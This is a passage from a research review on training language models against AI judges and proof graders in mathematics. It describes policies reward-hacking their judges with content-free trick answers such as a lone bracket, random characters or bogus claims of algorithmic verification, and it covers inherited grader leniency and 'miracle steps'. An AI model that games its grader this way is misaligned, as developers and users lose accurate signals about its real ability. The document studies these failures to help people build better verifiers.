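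Aggarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that the judge must be much more capable than the policy. Their evidence can't establish this, because they used the same policy in all these comparisons, so every improvement in the judge also widened its lead over the policy. Some results don't fit the idea well: their policy gained 3.6 points with itself as judge and almost nothing with the larger Llama model. Wang's 7B Qwen judge was about 15 times the size of his smaller policy, roughly the same ratio as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, and still came to accept nearly half the wrong answers.

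The judge's written reasoning may also help explain the results, especially why self-judging worked for Aggarwal and colleagues but not for Zhou, whose judge had to be brief. But written reasoning can't be essential, because the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* writes none.

The tasks also differ in how often the particular policy gets them wrong, which is what matters in theory. Ordinary difficulty isn't the cause, since GSM8K is the easiest of the problem sets yet produced the worst results. Zhou and Wang both used policies that were weak at the task or deliberately handicapped. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested the effect directly by training on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. Although carefully calibrated, the judge overestimated the policy's success on these problems, giving solutions an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. The policy's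 gain on the 500-problem test shrank to 1.9 points, compared with about 3.1 from training with the answer key, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Exploitation did not simply increase with the length of training. It appeared in the two studies that judged the fewest solutions, while the study that judged the most had the largest gains. Weak judges evidently fail fast, since $h$ passed 0.3 within 25 steps in most of Wang's pairings. A strong judge may also fail, but later, and the 100 steps of *Calibrated Decision Rewards* are too few to rule this out. Aggarwal and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 steps, but they report the policy's final accuracy, not how many wrong solutions the judge accepted during training. Unlike Wang, both successful studies also used a small penalty for drifting from the initial model, which would slow any exploitation.

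Finally, the studies measured accuracy differently. Wang's main results come from always choosing the most probable word, while the two successful studies sampled their test answers with moderate randomness. Some of the gains in those two studies could therefore be sampling sharpening, meaning that the judge made the policy more consistent without teaching it to solve new problems. That would still benefit anyone who uses the model in the same way. Testing the trained policies both ways, as Wang did, would show how much of the improvement comes from sharpening.

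## Training against judges that compare with a reference answer

Developers who have an answer key can show it to the judge, which then only has to check whether the two answers match. Judges can do this very well on ordinary solutions; the one Luong and colleagues tested accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers.

That figure applies to the kinds of wrong answers in the test, nearly all of which are wrong numbers or expressions. During training, a policy can give anything as its answer, such as a single bracket, random characters or a sentence claiming that the answer is correct. Developers rarely test judges on such answers, and some judges accept them.

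The damage can spread quickly because text that fools the judge on one problem may fool it on every problem. A policy that finds such text can stop doing mathematics altogether. Wang's policies, which were trained against judges without a reference, had to write a plausible solution to each new problem.

### Rescuing correct answers

Researchers usually add a judge when a reference exists because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. Xu and colleagues followed two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters through GRPO training on 5,000 difficult problems. By the end, the checker had rejected at least one correct attempt on about half of the problems. Early in training, it accepted no attempts on 50% of the problems, while larger language models found no correct attempts on only 35%. The checker's mistakes therefore left the policy with nothing to learn from on about 15% of the problems.

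Xu and colleagues trained a small judge, TinyV, to recover the lost answers, using 159,000 labelled examples. The model has 1.5 billion parameters. It takes the problem, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs true or false without reasoning. It checks only the answers the rules have rejected, and adds about 6% to the cost of training. The table compares policies trained with the rules alone to policies trained with both the rules and TinyV.

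| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The AMC test is so small that one problem is worth about 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues also trained on problems where the rules had wrongly rejected answers, which makes a judge more useful than it would be on an ordinary mix of problems. But a rule-based checker scored the other three tests, so the policies had not simply learned to produce answers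 that TinyV accepts while getting worse at mathematics.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit on DeepScaleR, a popular set of training problems that they had not selected in this way. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests before training. It reached 55.0% after training with rules alone, and 57.3% when a small reasoning model also rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. Longer training did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the same rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, adding a judge improved the result by 3.6 points.

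The lasting gap seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' finding that rejecting correct answers mostly does little permanent harm. In their arithmetic experiments, however, the policy could usually learn a style that the verifier accepted. This is harder on varied problems because the policy is never shown the reference answer, which could give an angle in either degrees or radians.

### A better test score and a worse training run

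Huang and colleagues tried to improve the small reasoning model that served as the judge in the run above, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. They then used the result, R1-Distill-Verifier, as a judge in the same kind of training run. The table compares it with the original and with two judges that other teams had trained for this task.

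| Judge added to the rules | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Share of correct answers accepted | Trick answers accepted | Policy's best average score | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 57.3% | No |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 55.6% | Yes |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 57.0% | No |
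| xVerify, 3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | – | No |

The second and third columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected, about a sixth of which were correct. These are the difficult cases, so the figures are worse than they would be on all answers. With the rules included, more than 95% of the answers each combination accepted were correct.

Fine-tuning improved the small DeepSeek model in both of these columns. Judging by the figures, it did not make the model more lenient on ordinary wrong answers, since both versions accepted roughly 5% of them. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen the fine-tuned judge, but it was the only one of the four that the policy exploited.

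At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 of the training problems and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with the references. GPT-4o's verdicts had closely matched human labels in an earlier check. For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's reward matched the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The judge's reward then rose sharply, while the GPT-4o reward fell and test accuracy collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the policy's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse.

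The policy had found two kinds of wrong answer that the judge would accept, a single symbol and a long string of random characters. On a problem whose answer was 0.3, the policy wrote only an opening curly bracket. The judge's written reasoning treated the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and equated that set with the number, and the judge accepted the answer. On another problem, the judge accepted a string of random characters as equivalent to 2,039,191.

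The same thing happened with two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 400 steps. The policy's best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone and 60.6% for General-Verifier. On the science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

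### Judges that reason and judges that only classify

Three of the judges in the table write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while xVerify immediately replies only "correct" or "incorrect". To compare how easily different judges can be fooled, Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of trick answer, including the two that the policy had discovered. The two versions of xVerify accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the trick answers, while the judges that reason accepted between 1.2% and 23.7%.

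Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick answer more chances to mislead the judge, as happened with the bracket. They also suggest that training a judge only to separate right from wrong teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. When they trained a policy with xVerify, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for all 550 steps. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end, about as high as with any of the other judges.

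This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because xVerify also differs from the other judges in its training data and, in some cases, its size. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same examples, once with reasoning and once without. Some judges that reason also did well. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted only 1.2% of the trick answers, although a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%. Judges that only classify can still be fooled when they have no reference answer. Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and his policies fooled all of them to some degree.

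The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are harder to explain. It accepted nearly a quarter of the answers consisting of a single symbol, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find it.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a more precise explanation. A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy sometimes produces the text that triggers it. They therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With $N$ responses per training step, this gives the pattern's exposure:

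$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern alone. The exposure is how many times per step the judge would reward the pattern at the start of training.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with 14 patterns of content-free answer. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the rates rotated between runs, so a pattern that the judge often accepted was common in some runs and rare in others. Before training with GRPO, they measured how often the fine-tuned model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it, and recorded the exposures as predictions.

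Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 responses per step, and used problems with whole-number answers. The judge was given the reference answer and provided the only reward, while a hidden program checked the answers independently. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test answers that used it successfully against the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

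The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, that pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often.

Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in each of six additional runs, which makes the calculation easy to follow. In one run, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge, the first pattern was a claim that the policy's "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, and the second was a claim that unnamed theorems proved it.

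| Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Accepted per step, out of 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60. It produced this pattern more than three times as often as the second. A developer who looked only at the judge would have worried more about the second pattern. In all six additional runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

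Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. A formula based on those runs predicted that exploitation would start at step 82 in the example above, with a range from 44 to 153. In all six additional runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

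The 12 out of 12 in the main result comes from runs that were not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. Each of the six additional runs started from its own policy. Exposure was always right for all nine starting policies, while FPR alone was always right for only two. FPR still helps identify which patterns are at risk at all. For the four judges in the main comparison, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher FPR than a randomly chosen unexploited one 94% of the time, and a higher exposure 97% of the time.

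Exposure doesn't predict what happens later in a run. In three of the six additional runs, the second planted pattern eventually replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the average reward is so high that only a more successful pattern can earn a positive advantage. The false positive rate may therefore matter more in long runs than at the start, provided the policy still produces the pattern occasionally.

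Blocking a single trick did not solve the problem either. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problem set was hard or easy. Before fine-tuning, the policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

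The reason lies in GRPO's comparison within groups. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, a pattern's average advantage in a large group is approximately

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The judges that were easy to fool accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. Suppose such a judge accepts a trick 61% of the time. The trick's average advantage is then 0.40 / 0.41, or about 0.98, on hard problems and −0.03 / 0.48, or about −0.06, on easy ones. Training therefore strongly reinforces the trick on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones, where honest attempts earn at least as much.

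This average advantage, weighted by how often the policy produces the pattern, predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it correctly gave low scores to patterns on easy problems.

The two problem sets also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Lyu and colleagues found the same difference in acceptance rates among problems from a single source, but they did not repeat the training using only those problems.

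### Why the more accurate judge was exploited more often

Lyu and colleagues could revisit the puzzling result in Huang and colleagues' experiments because their judges included both the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier and the model it came from. On 1,000 ordinary answers from their own policy, half of them correct, the fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 0.979 and the original had 0.933. Yet on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

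The accuracy test contained ordinary answers, but exploitation depended on how the judges treated answers with no content. The original judge accepted a single opening bracket on 13% of problems, and the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63%. For the words "Thought process:" alone, the rates were 37% and 61%. The policies had the same planted patterns under both judges, so the difference in exposure came entirely from these acceptance rates. The original judge had a pattern with an exposure above 1.92 in only one of its three runs, and that was the run in which the policy exploited it.

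Newer and larger judges are not necessarily safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model used here with its extended reasoning switched off, accepted the bracket on 85% of problems but accepted almost none of the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted none of the patterns on more than 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because its exposures were too low to make exploitation likely. The small version of xVerify again did well, with no exploitation in any of its runs.

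### What happened without planted patterns

None of the policies exploited a judge unless Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns first. Three of the 36 main runs were controls that used the same fine-tuning procedure with only genuine solutions. These runs used hard problems and the most vulnerable of the seven judges, but showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In another run without planted patterns, against R1-Distill-Verifier, only 5 of 76,800 responses matched any of the patterns.

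The original policy produced these patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first in the main runs. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy exploits once it triggers several, but not how often policies start triggering them on their own. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than any developer would include by accident, and a more realistic 3% to 3.8% in the six additional runs.

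The controls are only mildly reassuring, because Huang and colleagues' policy found the bracket and the random characters without either being planted. That policy was a larger base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. At 8,192 responses per step, it had written about 3.7 million solutions by step 450, nearly 50 times as many as a full control run. More attempts make a policy more likely to find a rare trick, although each success then makes up a smaller part of the update.

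Lyu and colleagues also counted only the 14 kinds of content-free answer as exploitation, so they would not have counted wrong answers that looked almost equal to the reference, even if the policy had learned to write them. Their results come from one small policy, and a more capable one might find tricks that nobody has thought to plant.

### Lenient and strict verifiers compared

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares lenient and strict verifiers on a task outside mathematics where a program can calculate the true reward. The task is to explain why a security system allowed or blocked a request from a software agent. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of website. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can determine exactly which features were responsible for a decision. The true reward is high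 when an explanation cites those features and no others.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against verifiers with various built-in faults, while also recording the true reward. One lenient verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features did not lower the score. The average number of features cited per explanation rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the verifier gave the final explanations an average score of 0.94, but their true score was 0.67, down from 0.73 before training. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.87. In mathematics, a judge that accepted any response containing the reference answer would similarly encourage a policy to list many possible answers.

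Arunkumar and colleagues compared the verifiers by how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations, taking into account how many training steps produced a usable signal. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). When they repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage was also much smaller. The lenient verifier described above reduced the true reward by about 0.22 in the original experiment but only by 0.02 to 0.10 in the repetition.

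The ratio may not be due to leniency alone. The lenient verifiers that did the most damage made systematic errors, while the strict ones that did noticeable damage all made random errors, because Arunkumar and colleagues created them by randomly changing which features counted as cited. The experiment therefore partly compares systematic errors with random ones, and the earlier theory already predicts that systematic errors are worse. The strict verifier with 30% of the features changed at random also caused a loss of 0.23 in true reward, about the same as the lenient verifier.

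One run used a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify which features each explanation cited, and compared them with the correct ones. This judge initially looked lenient, giving the untrained model's explanations an average of 0.88 when their true score was 0.73. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the model in training to exploit it, but the final true score was 0.87, the same as with the exact reward. On a separate set of test explanations, the judge's scores had instead been too low by 0.07 on average, and it had preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. It therefore ranked most pairs correctly, which matters more in GRPO-style training than the level of the scores. This was a single run, and recognising which features a text mentions is a much narrower task than grading a proof.

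## Models trained to write proofs with AI graders

A hidden program can show whether a policy has begun to exploit its judge when problems have known answers, but there is no such check for proofs in ordinary language. People can read only a tiny fraction of the proofs a policy writes during training, so developers use AI graders for the reward and often for much of the final evaluation. If the policy and the evaluator share a weakness, flawed proofs may go unnoticed and the results may look excellent.

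### What answer-only rewards leave in place

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns when its reward depends only on the final answer. They trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems with known answers. One copy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the other received a score for its entire solution.

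Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, and used it to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. A separate 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce these scores, and its output served as the reward.

Mang and colleagues also classified the unsound reasoning that led the answer-only policy to correct answers. Sometimes it divided by an expression without checking for zero, or declared a general rule after testing a few cases. In a category they call miracle steps, the derivation fails, but the policy then gives the correct answer without deriving it. In one example, the policy tries two pairs of functions that do not satisfy an equation. It then switches to the correct pair without explanation, tests it for n = 1 and declares it the only solution.

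The policy may have remembered such answers from its earlier training. When the researchers asked for answers without any reasoning, the correct one was among the policy's 64 most likely answers on 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other unsound reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. An answer-only reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the policy remembered it or derived it.

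The table shows how often some kinds of unsound reasoning occurred in solutions with correct answers.

| Kind of unsound reasoning | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions, such as division by zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

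Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the training scores and also checked the solutions in this comparison, so the rubric-trained policy could have looked better simply because it had learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. To test for this, the researchers had people check a sample of Gemini's verdicts. The verdicts agreed well with the human ones (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and did not favour the rubric-trained policy.

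The study's best-known result is less certain. The model trained with the rubric reward produced at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained with the answer-only reward. With so many attempts, even a slightly lenient checker can count a problem as solved when none of the attempts is sound. A checker that passes 1% of unsound solutions will pass at least one of 100 such solutions 63% of the time. The same checker graded both models, so the direction of the difference is more credible than the exact percentages.

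The experiment is good evidence that a model can inherit its verifier's leniency, in the weak sense that it keeps making errors the verifier passes. Both policies started from the same model and trained on the same problems, and the one with the stricter reward made far fewer of these errors. But the comparison leaves out the base model, so it does not show whether answer-only training made miracle steps more common or merely left them in place. The rubric reward also conveyed some of Gemini's mathematical knowledge, and Mang and colleagues could not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of grading the reasoning.

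Nor was the rubric reward free of leniency. Among solutions with correct answers that received the full 10 points, 17.6% were still unsound.

### How DeepSeek trained a proof verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, goes further and does without final answers. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Experts in mathematics scored a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The scoring instructions are strict in some respects. For example, a proof that relies on a result from a published paper cannot get full marks unless it also proves that result.

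A language model then learned to write a critique of each proof, followed by a score, without seeing a reference solution. If the expert's score is $s$ and the model's is $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted critique is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula penalises scores that are too high or too low equally. Suppose the verifier estimates that a proof is 60% likely to deserve a 1 and 40% likely to deserve a 0. A score of 1 earns an average reward of 0.6, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a score of 0 earns 0.4. The verifier therefore maximises its average reward by giving a 1 to any proof it rates as more likely right than wrong. A developer who considers accepting a wrong proof worse than rejecting a correct one would need a different formula.

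If only the score is rewarded, the verifier can also get credit for correctly giving a flawed proof a 0 when the flaw it reports doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the quality of the verifier's critiques, and another model learned to predict these ratings by checking whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the predicted rating, so a correct score with an invented justification receives little reward.

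With this addition, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Meta-verification mainly guards against false objections. It does little about errors the verifier misses, which are the source of leniency.

### How the proof writer earns its reward

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the proof generator, must write a proof and then assess it on the same scale. They introduced the self-assessment because the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$ and the policy gives it $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

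$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. The table shows some possible rewards when that rating is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that fails to prove the statement still earns a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure, but nothing if it claims success. This encourages the policy to look for and repair flaws before submitting the proof.

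But the formula compares the policy's assessment with the verifier's score, which may be wrong. Suppose the verifier overlooks a fatal error and gives the proof a 1. A policy that notices the error and gives itself a 0 receives 0.76, whereas one that declares the proof perfect receives 1. The reward therefore encourages honesty only where the verifier is right, and it trains the policy to judge as leniently as the verifier does. This leniency could also carry over to later rounds, since each new verifier starts from a model trained both to write proofs and to grade them.

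### Labelling new proofs without people

As the policy improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs newly labelled proofs to keep up with them. At first, experts labelled these proofs with the help of the verifier's critiques. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times. The critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
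3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score. If no valid critique reports a flaw, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The procedure works well for flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each critique has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, 16 independent critiques will all miss it 44% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only 4%. More computation can produce more accurate labels than a single critique would, and training on these labels can make the next verifier better at finding the flaw on its first try.

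If the verifier never finds a flaw in a proof, repeating the check does not help. The proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns from a label that wrongly marks it as correct. In the last two rounds of training, the automated procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks confirmed good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate.

### Who checked DeepSeek's proofs

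For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, then repeatedly revised the most promising proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each competition problem, but the final verifier alone graded some of the other tests.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
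|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of points) | Experts |
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO model on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
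| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Proofs improve with repeated revision | DeepSeek's verifier |

The experts' grades are strong evidence that the system can write correct proofs of very difficult problems. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work, so the verifier seems fairly reliable when it checks a proof 64 times. A single check is a much weaker test. If only one critique in 64 would find a flaw, the proof would probably fail the full test but would pass a single check 98% of the time.

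The tests graded by DeepSeek's verifier are less convincing. DeepSeek used earlier versions of that verifier to train the policy, so any error they consistently missed would probably count in the policy's favour. GPT-5 and Gemini were not trained with it. The expert-graded comparison on IMO-ProofBench avoids this problem.

Shao and colleagues do not report training the same policy with a more lenient or a stricter verifier, or how often the verifier wrongly accepted the policy's proofs early and late in training. Their results show that training with an AI grader can produce a capable proof writer, but they leave open how much of the grader's leniency the model acquired.

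### QED-Nano: a small model and a fast grader

In *QED-Nano* (April 2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write olympiad proofs. The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, and then trained with GRPO on a grader's scores. Imitation could be another way for a verifier's leniency to affect a model. If DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs have recurring flaws that its verifier overlooks, a model that imitates them can learn the same flaws without ever being graded by that verifier.

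QED-Nano's reinforcement-learning stage used about 5,000 problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each one, with points for partial progress, deductions for certain faults, and a list of claims that earn no points. The schemes were inspired by ProofGrader, a grading method from Ma and colleagues, who count QED-Nano among its users. However, ProofGrader has o3 grade every proof five times, which would be slow in a training run with 1,024 proofs per step.

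Qu and colleagues wanted a faster grader and compared the candidates in a way suited to GRPO. They subtracted the grader's average score on each problem from its score for each proof, did the same with the reference grades, and took the average absolute difference between the two results. A grader that gives every proof two extra points has zero error on this measure, because the excess wouldn't affect GRPO. If a grader gives two extra points to only one of four proofs, that proof's relative score is 1.5 points too high and the others are 0.5 points too low, for an average error of 0.75.

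They used this measure to choose the instructions and then the model. On 438 solutions with human grades, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had an error of 1.21 points with instructions to follow the marking scheme strictly. Four other sets of instructions gave errors between 1.36 and 1.57. Qu and colleagues then compared versions of the grader on 60 of the training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference:

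| Grader | Error without a reference solution | Error with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

They chose the first version, without a reference solution. In this test, using the smaller model instead of the larger one added only 0.03 points of error and made grading much cheaper and faster.

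This test relies on Gemini's grades, though, so it would not reveal errors that Gemini and the GPT-OSS models share. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were 1.37 points too high on the planted errors in Ospanov and colleagues' study, which matters here if the excess was uneven. The measure also treats uneven errors alike, whether the grader scores a false proof too high or a sound one too low. All three versions still have an error of about 1.2 points on a 7-point scale, which is substantial.

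Qu and colleagues removed the easiest problems and used no penalty for drifting from the initial model, which could make it easier for the policy to exploit the grader. But they also removed problems on which the policy never succeeded, which should reduce the risk that the only success in a group is a proof the grader wrongly accepted.

### What QED-Nano learned

Gemini 3 Pro graded the final proofs. The table gives the percentage of available points on two sets of proof problems and the percentage of correct answers on IMO-AnswerBench, Luong and colleagues' collection of short-answer olympiad problems.

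| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with a long search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

The last column offers the most reassuring evidence about the grader. QED-Nano did not train on answer-only problems, yet reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on them by 10 points, which persuasive writing alone could not have done. But part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers, which would raise the score even if its mathematics did not improve. After the imitation stage, the model often rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in early training about 60% of its attempts ran past the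 length limit.

During the reinforcement-learning stage, the score rose by 11.6 points on ProofBench but by only 0.5 on IMO-ProofBench. The training grader used instructions adapted from ProofBench's and the same type of marking scheme, so the policy may have partly learned to satisfy that style of grading. The difference in gains only suggests this, because the two tests also contain different problems and scores vary noticeably between repetitions. Human grades for proofs from before and after this stage would help explain the difference.

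An experienced evaluator from Qu and colleagues' team reviewed a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini on most problems, although Gemini occasionally graded slightly more generously. The largest disagreement was over QED-Nano's solution to the second problem of the 2025 IMO. The solution used a long calculation instead of a geometric argument, and the evaluator judged it incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

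Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking and did not regard this solution as an example, because other models often tried similar approaches. This is a reasonable argument against the solution being a trick peculiar to QED-Nano, but not against inherited leniency in the weak sense. The review also compared human judgement with Gemini's grades, not with those of GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, the developers compared graders only before training the policy and did not train the policy with different graders.

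### How judges of proofs acquire their own leniency

Both projects need a good grader, and other teams have concentrated on building one. The main obstacle is the shortage of labelled proofs, particularly incorrect ones. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in February 2026 as *Proof-RM*, used language models to produce the proofs and most of the labels. Four models wrote new proofs, rephrased known ones or filled in steps that the researchers had removed. Three models then gave each proof a total of five verdicts, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed.

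People audited a sample from each of the 30 combinations of problem source, writing method and model, and 12 combinations failed. The unanimous verdict of several judges was therefore often not good enough, even by the audit's fairly tolerant standards. In the 18 combinations that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. Building the final collection of 20,904 labelled proofs took less than a tenth of the human work of full manual labelling.

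Training on the remaining wrong labels could make the new verifier lenient in the same way as the models that supplied them. The filter also discards the proofs on which judges disagree, which are probably the most useful for training the verifier on difficult cases.

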